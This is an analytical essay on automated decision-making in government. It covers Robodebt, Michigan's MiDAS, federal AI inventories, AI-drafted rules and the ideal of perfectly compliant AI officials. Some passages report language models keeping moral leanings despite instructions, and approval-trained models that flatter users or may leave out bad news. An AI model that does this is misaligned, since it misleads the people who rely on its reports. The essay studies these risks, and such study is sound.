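Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and imposed harsher penalties. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. Claimants later described its methods in a federal lawsuit. If an employer's quarterly report conflicted with a claimant's own, the system could spread the quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she had stopped using when she found work. If she did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take the money from her wages or tax refund.

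A mismatch may show that the agency overpaid someone but not that she lied, so the designers treated silence as evidence of intent. When the state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, it concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another group of findings, and about 44 percent of those were also wrong.

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the agency for violating their right to due process, and the state settled the case for $20 million.

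Robodebt and MiDAS are notorious failures, so they are a poor guide to how often automation goes wrong. They also relied largely on fixed rules, whereas many agencies are now adopting systems that learn from data or write text.

### What American agencies report

In April 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget published an inventory of AI in the federal government. It lists 3,611 uses that 56 agencies reported for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), 1,818 of these uses are in operation or on trial. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report.

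Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main federal disability benefit programs, listed 33 uses and classed nine as high-impact. That breakdown comes from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial version of the list based on OMB's data.

The inventory omits much automation. OMB's memo to agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), does not count a system as AI if people wrote all the rules it follows, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not have counted. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also does not require agencies to list each use of off-the-shelf commercial software separately, unless the use is high-impact.

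The definition of high-impact is narrow too, because the AI's output must be a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Suppose a model summarizes the warehouse worker's medical file and leaves out the scan that shows her injury. The examiner reads only the summary and refuses her claim. The agency could say that the examiner's judgment was the basis for the decision, although the omission in the summary determined the outcome. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 uses that fell into categories OMB presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. Many cited the "principal basis" test. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

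For high-impact uses, OMB requires testing, human oversight and, where appropriate, prompt human review and a chance to appeal. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. They were still working on one for 78, considered the requirement inapplicable to 34, and left the answer blank for 317. Outsiders can't tell from a blank answer whether the safeguard exists. People may still be able to appeal in those cases. A disability claimant, for example, may have ordinary appeal rights whatever software the examiner used.

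Some of the tools check whether officials are following the president's policies. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families, which funds social programs, has two that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with his orders against diversity programs. They resemble a small part of the presidential proxy that Rozenshtein described. The president signed the orders, but someone else had to decide what wording in a grant would count as a conflict.

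### Rules that software drafts

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's general counsel wanted complete drafts within 30 days and said rules only had to be "good enough". According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

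An official who asks Gemini for a rule on lifting in warehouses might get back a limit of fifty pounds and ten pages of reasons. If he approves the draft, he has formally chosen the limit, but perhaps nobody has compared fifty pounds with forty. In hard-look review, courts examine the reasons given in a rule's preamble, though staff recalled a presenter describing most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad". If a model invents those reasons after the limit is chosen, a judge may be reviewing reasons that no official had.

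Agencies are also using AI to find rules to repeal. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool for this. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The target of half is political, but which rules are chosen could depend largely on how designers tell the model to recognize an unnecessary rule.

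Sometimes an agency chooses a scoring method without asking for public comment. In May 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would use AI to re-score at least five years of audit data on organizations that receive federal money. National Law Review's *When the Auditor Is an Algorithm*, which takes the hospitals' side, objects that the department acted through a press release and letters to state officials. The scores could affect who loses funding, much as a published rule could.

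Outsiders can seldom find out how carefully anyone checked the AI's work. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, according to the abstract of a paper by the law professor Bridget Dooling (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Someone who wants to challenge the use of AI in a rule may therefore not know which rule to challenge. Using AI also does not automatically create a federal record that an agency must keep (Graham, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States began studying how agencies process public comments, including their use of algorithmic tools (Legal 500, *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input*, 2026).

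Ascher sensibly suggests that agencies should not use a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to verify that it fits all of them. Agencies may lack the staff even for the easier checks. The Department of Transportation lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, by ProPublica's figures. In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, an Agriculture Department official says his agency no longer has the resources to keep a person involved in every AI task.

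### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output despite signs that it is wrong. If reviewers have this bias, their approval adds little, and the designer's choices determine the outcome. Research on how strong the bias is among officials has found mixed results.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making", Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, 904 people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whichever source it came from. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suspected that the civil servants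 had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

Following advice selectively may be harder to detect than following it blindly. An examiner who accepts the computer's warnings about one group and overrides them for another is using discretion, but he can cite the computer's output whenever it supports his decision.

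Reviewers can also correct a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a system scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help call workers decide which to investigate. A technical fault made it show wrong scores for some reports. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020) that workers were more likely to override the system when its score was wrong. These workers could compare the score with the call and other records, while an examiner who sees only an AI summary has much less information to check it against.

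The scholar Ben Green is more pessimistic. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also warned that such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. Michigan's experience supports him, since many fraud findings there were wrong even when staff had taken part.

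### What voters feel they have lost

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how AI in government affects people's sense of control. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analyzed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail risk assessments. In some versions officials did the work, and in others AI did some of it, with clear benefits. Others described the same benefits but also warned that the government might come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

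On a seven-point scale, average trust in government was 3.21 when people read about officials doing the work and 3.71 when they read about the benefits of AI doing it, without a warning. But their sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. Among people who read a warning, the sense of losing control was between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust was lower than it was with officials. About two-thirds or more of this group wanted the state to use less AI.

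The effects of the warnings are not very surprising, because the warnings described ways people might lose control. The version about officials apparently had no matching warning about prejudiced examiners or lost files. One of the two questions about trust also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which the favorable descriptions had just suggested it would. Even without a warning, people's sense of losing control rose. This rise was smaller but is more interesting, because it suggests that a system can work well and still leave people feeling less in charge. However, a feeling about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how much control voters really have.

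### When inspecting the code helps

Defenders of automation can accept that discretion moves to designers and still prefer it there. An agency may never discover that one examiner distrusts a clinic, and retraining him would not affect his colleagues. If the software has the same bias, an auditor can find it, a court can rule on it, and a programmer can correct it for every claimant at once. Schmitz and Bryson argue that gaps in responsibility come from how people design systems and institutions, and that well-designed AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent.

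This is a good argument, and Robodebt partly supports it. Because the government had used the same formula so many times, it could identify hundreds of thousands of people and refund them together. It would be much harder to find everyone whom a few dozen harsh examiners had wrongly refused over the same period. But any accountant could have understood the formula, and government lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began. The scheme still lasted for years, because officials who knew of the warning did not stop it and the people who received bills did not know about the warning.

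Inspection therefore helps only if people outside the agency can see the rule and make someone with authority reconsider it. The agency must also correct its earlier decisions, since fixing the code does not help people it has already billed. There must also be a way to tell that the rule is wrong. For Robodebt, the statute provided one by requiring the agency to use each fortnight's income. No statute specifies whether a fraud cutoff should be 70 or 90, but publishing the number would at least let legislators and claimants argue about it.

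Systems that learn from examples are much harder to inspect. An agency can publish its cutoff of 70, but reading the code of a large model won't explain why the warehouse worker's claim scored 72. An auditor could still change one fact in her file, such as the name of the clinic, and see whether the score falls. This works only if the agency has kept her file, the instructions it gave the model and the exact version of the model that scored her claim. Schmitz and Bryson point out that nothing guarantees digital systems will produce such records or that anyone will preserve them.

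## Does compliant AI fulfil the ideal?

Suppose an agency solves these problems. It publishes its cutoffs, keeps proper records and corrects its past mistakes, and its software does what elected principals want. A believer in the transmission-belt ideal could then say that engineers have built what reformers could only wish for, an official who passes on instructions and adds nothing.

### The case for fulfilment

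The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An administrative act is legitimate when it carries out the will of an elected principal.
2. Administrative acts depart from that will mainly because officials follow their own judgment.
3. Compliant AI carries out its instructions without resistance or aims of its own.
4. Therefore an agency that replaces its officials with compliant AI removes the main obstacle to legitimate administration.

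A careful defender would choose law-following AI, so that the system obeys the president only within the statutes Congress has passed. She would also compare it with real examiners, who make mistakes too. Suppose the instructions and the facts settle 80 of every 100 disability claims, and examiners get 12 of those 80 wrong while the software gets 2 wrong. With the software, the number of people who receive exactly what the law requires rises from 68 to 78. In the other 20 cases the law leaves a choice, and someone has to make it under either system. The open texture of rules therefore limits how far anyone can realize the ideal, but it is no reason to prefer the examiners.

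Software can also treat like cases alike. Rozenshtein, who fears what AI will do to the presidency, accepts that the Constitution might favor automated enforcement. A system that treats identical violations identically could satisfy the guarantee of equal protection, and it might satisfy due process too if it makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

Compliant AI would also end vetoes by unelected staff. A career official who dislikes a new safety rule can delay it for eighteen months, ask for another study, or read it so narrowly that it changes nothing. Critics of bureaucracy call this friction, meaning delay, questioning, reinterpretation or refusal by officials between an order and its execution. The public may never learn that the official was stalling. *Slaughter* lets the president fire the head of her agency, but he may still not know that she is holding up the rule.

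Many laws fail for lack of enforcement. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the implementation deficit and treats it as a problem of legitimacy. When many people get away with breaking a rule, others become less willing to keep it. If inspectors can visit only one warehouse in a hundred each year, an employer who buys safe shelving may lose business to one who doesn't. Engel thinks language models could make enforcement nearly perfect wherever people's activities leave digital traces.

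Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) come close to the same conclusion in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They suggest, as one of its speculative benefits, that it could "reliably transmit democratic input from legislative bodies to agencies".

Premise 2 is doubtful as it stands. In Robodebt, ministers' policy departed from Parliament's statute, and the software carried out the policy. Law-following AI might have refused, which gives the defender another reason to choose it.

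Premise 3 describes what engineers are aiming for more than what they have achieved. Engel and his colleagues gave four language models three versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. When the sacrifice meant pulling a lever, all four models chose it more often than people did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge, or letting one patient die to save five others, Claude rarely chose it, while the other three often did. When the researchers told the models which moral theory to apply, Gemini's answers changed readily, Llama's hardly changed, and Claude's were difficult to shift toward utilitarian reasoning. A benefits office seldom faces such dilemmas, and newer models may follow instructions better. But the results show that a model's answers can reflect moral leanings that no legislature gave it, and that an instruction may not remove them.

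### Four ways for the ideal to fail

Even if engineers make premise 3 true, something may be wrong with the ideal itself. Critics of the ideal tend to run together four different charges:

- It is *incoherent* if it asks for something impossible. A majority cycle leaves an agency with no majority preference to carry out. An agency also cannot obey both Congress and the president when they give it opposite orders.
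- It is *indeterminate* if administrators can follow it in several incompatible ways. The ban on vehicles in the park is an example, because one guard can admit bicycles and another can refuse them without either making a mistake.
- It is *incomplete* if administrators could follow it perfectly and their government would still lack something that legitimacy requires.
- It is *undesirable* if we would be worse off with administrators who followed it perfectly.

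Better technology affects each objection differently, so it matters which is right. If the ideal is impossible, AI cannot realize it, because no computer can turn a majority cycle into a preference or find an answer that a statute does not contain. If the ideal is incomplete, we can add what is missing, perhaps with the help of AI. But if it is undesirable, better AI makes things worse, because the slowness and disobedience of human officials were protecting us.

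The charge of incoherence depends on arguments about voting and rival principals that would apply even without computers. It is also easier to avoid than it looks, because a defender can adopt the procedural version of the ideal, in which only the enacted statute counts, and add that the statute takes precedence when the president disagrees with it. The other three charges are harder to avoid, and AI has prompted new arguments for them.

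### Rozenshtein's reductio

Rozenshtein's warning about a presidential preference proxy is also an argument against unitary executive theory. He starts from two Supreme Court opinions, of 2010 and 2020, which justify presidential control by pointing out that the whole nation elects the president. He thinks this is a bad argument, but he accepts it to see where it leads:

1. If presidential control makes executive decisions legitimate, more of it should make them more legitimate.
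2. A proxy that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would give him nearly perfect control.
3. The proxy would therefore be the high point of democratic accountability.
4. But perfect presidential control is a recipe for autocracy.
5. So there is something wrong with the theory.

Philosophers call this a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a claim by showing that it leads somewhere absurd.

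Much depends on why step 4 seems true. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda that Lawfare published in May, describes what we would lose if compliant AI replaced officials. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, partly because a later president's prosecutors might charge them. They also leak. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. By default, an AI system would neither refuse nor leak, since its makers would build it to obey and to keep secrets. It might also finish carrying out an illegal order before a judge could stop it. The American system of checks and balances may rest on the assumption that human beings would carry out the president's orders.

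*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a broader version of this point, arguing that states serve their people largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. Even an autocrat needs enough people willing to cooperate. A president who needs three million civilian employees has to persuade many of them that his orders are at least tolerable, which he wouldn't have to do with compliant AI.

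In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) compare the civil service to ballast because its size and continuity make sudden changes of course difficult. They warn that a president could redirect an automated welfare program to favor one group by changing a single prompt, but admit that the same technology could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly.

A defender of presidential control can accept all of this and still reject step 5. If a car can go 300 miles an hour, we may want to limit its speed, but that doesn't show that someone other than the owner should choose where it goes. Similarly, unitary executive theory concerns who should direct the executive branch, while the alarm in step 4 may be about how much anyone directing it can do. Justice Gorsuch took roughly this position in *Slaughter*, combining presidential control with stricter limits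 on delegation.

We can test this reply by imagining that the perfectly obedient system serves Congress instead. Many people would be less alarmed, because two chambers would have to agree before it did anything. But I suspect few would be comfortable if a narrow majority could have all its decisions enforced overnight, with no official able to object. Some of the alarm is therefore about the power itself, whoever holds it.

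The reply succeeds if the reductio is meant to refute presidential control. The reductio shows that fully realizing the ideal would be undesirable while the executive has such broad powers, but it does not show that a career official has a better claim than the president to decide anything.

The reply also creates a problem for the defender. Suppose a president uses an obedient system to audit every newspaper that criticizes him, and each audit is technically lawful. The audits carry out an elected principal's will, so by premise 1 they are legitimate. But under premise 1, elections have authority because voters can choose freely, and voters who hear only from frightened newspapers cannot. Limits on power therefore can't be an entirely separate value, because the ideal needs some of them to keep premise 1 true. To that extent, the ideal is also incomplete.

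Friction is still not a good way to limit power. An official who can stall an illegal arrest can stall a lawful safety rule just as easily, and Weber thought that Prussian officials had mostly protected the landed nobility. Law-following AI would in principle refuse the arrest and issue the rule without delay. But it would not stop an order that is cruel but lawful, such as the audits, whereas a human official might refuse to carry them out or at least tell a reporter.

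When Goldsmith asked why greater presidential control was necessarily bad, Rozenshtein began by saying that it was not necessarily bad. In their agenda, he, O'Keefe and Winter say reasonable people can disagree about how far bureaucratic friction should check a president. They ask when that friction is essential to liberty and whether AI could remove the friction that is not.

### Penalties for a world with few inspectors

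Full enforcement creates a different problem, because a legislature that expects to catch few offenders may set penalties accordingly. If *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine, the average cost of an offense is

*C* = *p* × *F*.

Suppose Congress requires people on disability benefits to report earnings within ten days, and thinks a late report should cost about $50 on average. It expects the agency to notice only one late report in twenty, so it sets the fine at $1,000. Years later, software that reads bank records catches every late report. The average cost is now $1,000, twenty times what Congress wanted, although the statute hasn't changed. If the injured warehouse worker earns $40 minding a neighbor's children and reports it on the twelfth day, she owes $1,000.

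Rozenshtein argues that AI could do this across the whole of American law. There are thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and officials have always had to ignore most minor violations. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), holding that courts generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce, because agencies must ration scarce resources. Once enforcement takes few resources, that reason disappears. A president might even argue that his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed requires him to enforce all of them fully.

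Bullock and colleagues give the example of rolling stops. Drivers often roll through a stop sign when the intersection is empty, which is illegal, but police mostly ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers. In 2022 the federal road safety agency had the company recall the software, because regulators could now see every rolling stop it made.

They also see an advantage in strict enforcement, which exposes laws that were tolerable only because officials ignored them. Legislators can then amend those laws. In the benefits example, Congress could cut the fine to $50. Everyone who reported late would pay the same modest amount, which seems fairer than a $1,000 fine for one unlucky person in twenty.

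This is a good reply where the legislature can act, but automation changes who has to act. Suppose both chambers want to cut the fine and the president wants to keep it. Before the software, the president would have needed Congress's agreement to make the penalty twenty times harsher. Now that automation has had that effect, Congress needs his agreement, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, to reverse it. Congress could partly protect itself by requiring agencies to submit old penalties for review before automating their enforcement, but it would have to pass that law first.

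Full enforcement also tends to reach some people before others. Bullock and colleagues describe the tax agency's automated audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The software targets these returns because they are simple enough for it to handle, so the agency audits these claimants at a high rate, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could also examine rich people's complicated returns, which would help restore the equal treatment claimed in the case for fulfilment. Until then, an agency could enforce the law strictly against people with simple finances and loosely against everyone else without any official having decided that it should.

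It is less clear whether full enforcement counts against the ideal. If Congress relied on lax enforcement, then fining everyone $1,000 departs from its will and so violates the ideal. The fault lies with a literal system that follows the statute's words and ignores the assumption behind them. The objection counts against the ideal only if Congress never considered how strictly the statute would be enforced. Its instruction could then mean "fine everyone $1,000" or "deter late reports about this much", and an agency could claim to be faithful either way, which supports the charge of indeterminacy. Rozenshtein does not name a statute for which Congress relied on lax enforcement, and since Congress has 535 members who may have expected different things, the second situation is probably common.

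### What officials send back

A transmission belt moves power in one direction, but agencies also send information back. Suppose an agency's rule is that anyone who can sit for six hours can do a desk job. Several examiners notice that a new painkiller lets injured claimants sit that long but leaves them too drowsy to work. They complain to their supervisors, and eventually the agency changes the rule. An AI system that applied the original rule perfectly could go on refusing these claimants indefinitely.

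Lambert's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who distinguishes two projects that both promise a more responsive government. The first would make officials respond to the people at the top, using AI to get around staff who resist. The second would make officials respond to the public and give them more freedom to fix obvious problems. Information would move in both directions, so that even an agency's goals could change as it learns. Perfect compliance would complete the first project but might well defeat the second.

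Obedience can also damage the information that leaders receive. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells a story from the Qin court in ancient China, in which the minister Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. The emperor could still give any order, but nobody would tell him anything that Zhao Gao disliked. Niu sees a similar danger in language models, because developers train them partly on human approval and the models often agree with a user's mistaken opinions. A system trained on a president's reactions may learn to leave out bad news.

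Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. He thinks such governments may be absorbing failures where the public can't see them. But the same pattern would appear if these governments actually had fewer failures, so it is weak evidence of concealment.

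Officials also give reasons to citizens. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that because automated tools rely on statistical regularities, they can obscure who is responsible, mishandle unusual cases and weaken a person's claim to have someone consider her situation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes a system's performance from its authority to decide. He points out that social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and be heard, yet faced a crisis because the public doubted their right to set the rules. He argues that people want rules from a source they recognize, reasons they can follow and a real chance to challenge the result.

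Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, whereas premise 1 is about whether it is rightful. People can accept an unjust agency or distrust a fair one. Still, the warehouse worker has a reason to want an explanation, however she feels about the agency. She may know something the agency doesn't, but she can't know which fact to correct unless it tells her why it refused her.

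A defender may reply that AI could do both jobs better than people. The drowsy claimants might be scattered among forty examiners who never compare notes. Software could search two million files and find the pattern in an afternoon. It could write every claimant a clear letter in her own language and answer her questions at any hour. Abiri himself recommends short letters that give reasons in plain language, followed by a second look at disputed decisions.

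The reply is convincing about what AI could do, but a compliant system does it only as long as its principal wants. An examiner may mention the painkiller even though her superiors have made clear they would rather not hear about it. Software will report the pattern if told to look, but a president who dislikes the cost of more awards can tell it to stop. Someone other than the president must therefore be able to require the reports. Similarly, a letter that clearly explains the six-hour rule does little for a claimant if nobody who can change the decision will read her answer.

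This objection supports the charge that the ideal is incomplete, even on its own terms. Legislators cannot sensibly revise their instructions if they never learn what effects those instructions have, however faithfully the agency carries them out. We can fix this by adding channels for information and appeals, without giving officials any power to override elected principals.

### A decision that nobody made

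Suppose a preference proxy refuses the warehouse worker's claim because it correctly predicts that the president would have refused it. The president still did not make the decision, because nobody asked him.

We treat this difference as important elsewhere. A pollster might be nearly certain how a woman will vote, but he may not fill in her ballot. She is entitled to vote differently than he predicts, and voting is an act, not just a fact about her opinions. Deciding can also change what someone wants. A president who read the worker's file might see a case he had never imagined and revise his view of back injuries altogether.

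Bullock and colleagues take a more favorable view of prediction when it represents ordinary citizens. If a "digital twin", a model of one person's political preferences, represented her interests correctly 99 percent of the time, they think it could reasonably speak for her where she lacked the time or knowledge to speak for herself. They also ask whether people would lose some dignity by handing over their part in democracy. Unlike a president who appoints a proxy to decide about other people, a citizen who appoints a twin gives up some of her own influence. Even with 99 percent accuracy, an agency that decides two million claims a year would have 20,000 wrong predictions.

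Accountability is also a difficulty. Engel explains that German constitutional law requires two kinds of legitimacy. A decision needs a basis in a statute, and the official who makes it must hold office through a chain of appointments that leads back to Parliament. A proxy might meet the first requirement, but it fails the second because it holds no office. Bullock and colleagues add that nobody can punish an AI system as they would a person. If the worker asks who refused her, the agency can name the president, but he has never heard of her. It can also name the engineers, but they will say they only built a model of him.

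The usual reply is that the president can ratify the decisions afterwards, much as the law lets an employer adopt a contract that an employee signed without permission. But the employer's agreement normally counts only if he knows the important facts. If the president spent one minute on each of two million claims, ratifying a single year's decisions would take about 33,000 hours, or almost a full four-year term of working day and night.

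He could instead announce that he approves everything the system decided in March. This would at least give the public someone to blame, as a minister takes the blame for a junior official he has never met, but it wouldn't mean he had considered the worker's claim. Niu worries that even case-by-case approval can become empty, because it is easier to sign a polished draft than to reconstruct the evidence behind it. Whoever selects the documents and writes the drafts then makes most of the decisions, even though the person at the top keeps the right to decide.

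Human examiners also often guess what their superiors would want, so the objection isn't specific to AI. But an examiner makes the decision himself and can explain it at a hearing, and his agency can discipline him if he decided carelessly. When software replaces him, decisions still depend on such guesses, but nobody has to defend them.

Ratification can therefore make the president responsible for a decision. The ideal requires that responsibility and a prediction alone does not provide it, so this part of the objection supports the charge of incompleteness. But ratification cannot create a prior choice where the president had made none. Where he had no view, his past statements may fit several answers equally well, and the ideal then does not determine which is right, however accurately the proxy has learned his habits. If he approves the system in advance and lets it fill such gaps, he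 has authorized its choices, but this is delegation, which is what raised doubts about human agencies.

### Whom the system obeys

Bullock and colleagues think better transmission is a real gain but not enough for a free society. They borrow the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only between a state too weak to protect people and one strong enough to dominate them. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the government powerful surveillance tools or by giving private groups so much power that the government can no longer govern. They also warn that if governments control AGI but do not deliberately spread that control, very few people will make the decisions. They therefore recommend combining AI with human administrators who continue to exercise judgment and remain accountable. In terms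 of the four charges, they think the ideal is incomplete and becomes undesirable when control is too concentrated.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter are more worried about what happens by default. They expect developers to build government systems that obey their principals, and ultimately the president, unless the law requires otherwise. The president would then command a "coordinated swarm of loyal robotic bureaucrats". They accept that this could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters, but they mainly argue that it would be undesirable without new safeguards. They disagree about how large a role AI should have in government, though none of them would exclude it.

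The two groups also have different principals in mind. Bullock and colleagues hope that AGI will transmit the wishes of legislatures. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter think the executive is better placed to use AI, because it can act as a unit, while Congress is many people, which is why Shepsle called it a "they". Their view seems more realistic, because in the United States the people who write a government system's instructions work for the president. Unless the system is designed to give statutes priority, making it more obedient to those instructions could make it less faithful to Congress.

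They ask whether designers could build the other branches' powers into the system. The system might report certain abuses to Congress automatically, send committees regular updates, comply with subpoenas and obey court orders without waiting for an official's permission. Congress might also have to approve each system before an agency used it for a particular job. These measures would replace some of what whistleblowers and reluctant officials do now with rules that lawmakers had chosen.

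They would also give the system more than one principal. Suppose the president orders it to keep a surveillance program secret, and a statute requires it to tell a Senate committee. The president's lawyers say the statute is unconstitutional, and no court has ruled. Whether the system reports the program will depend on which side its designers told it to believe.
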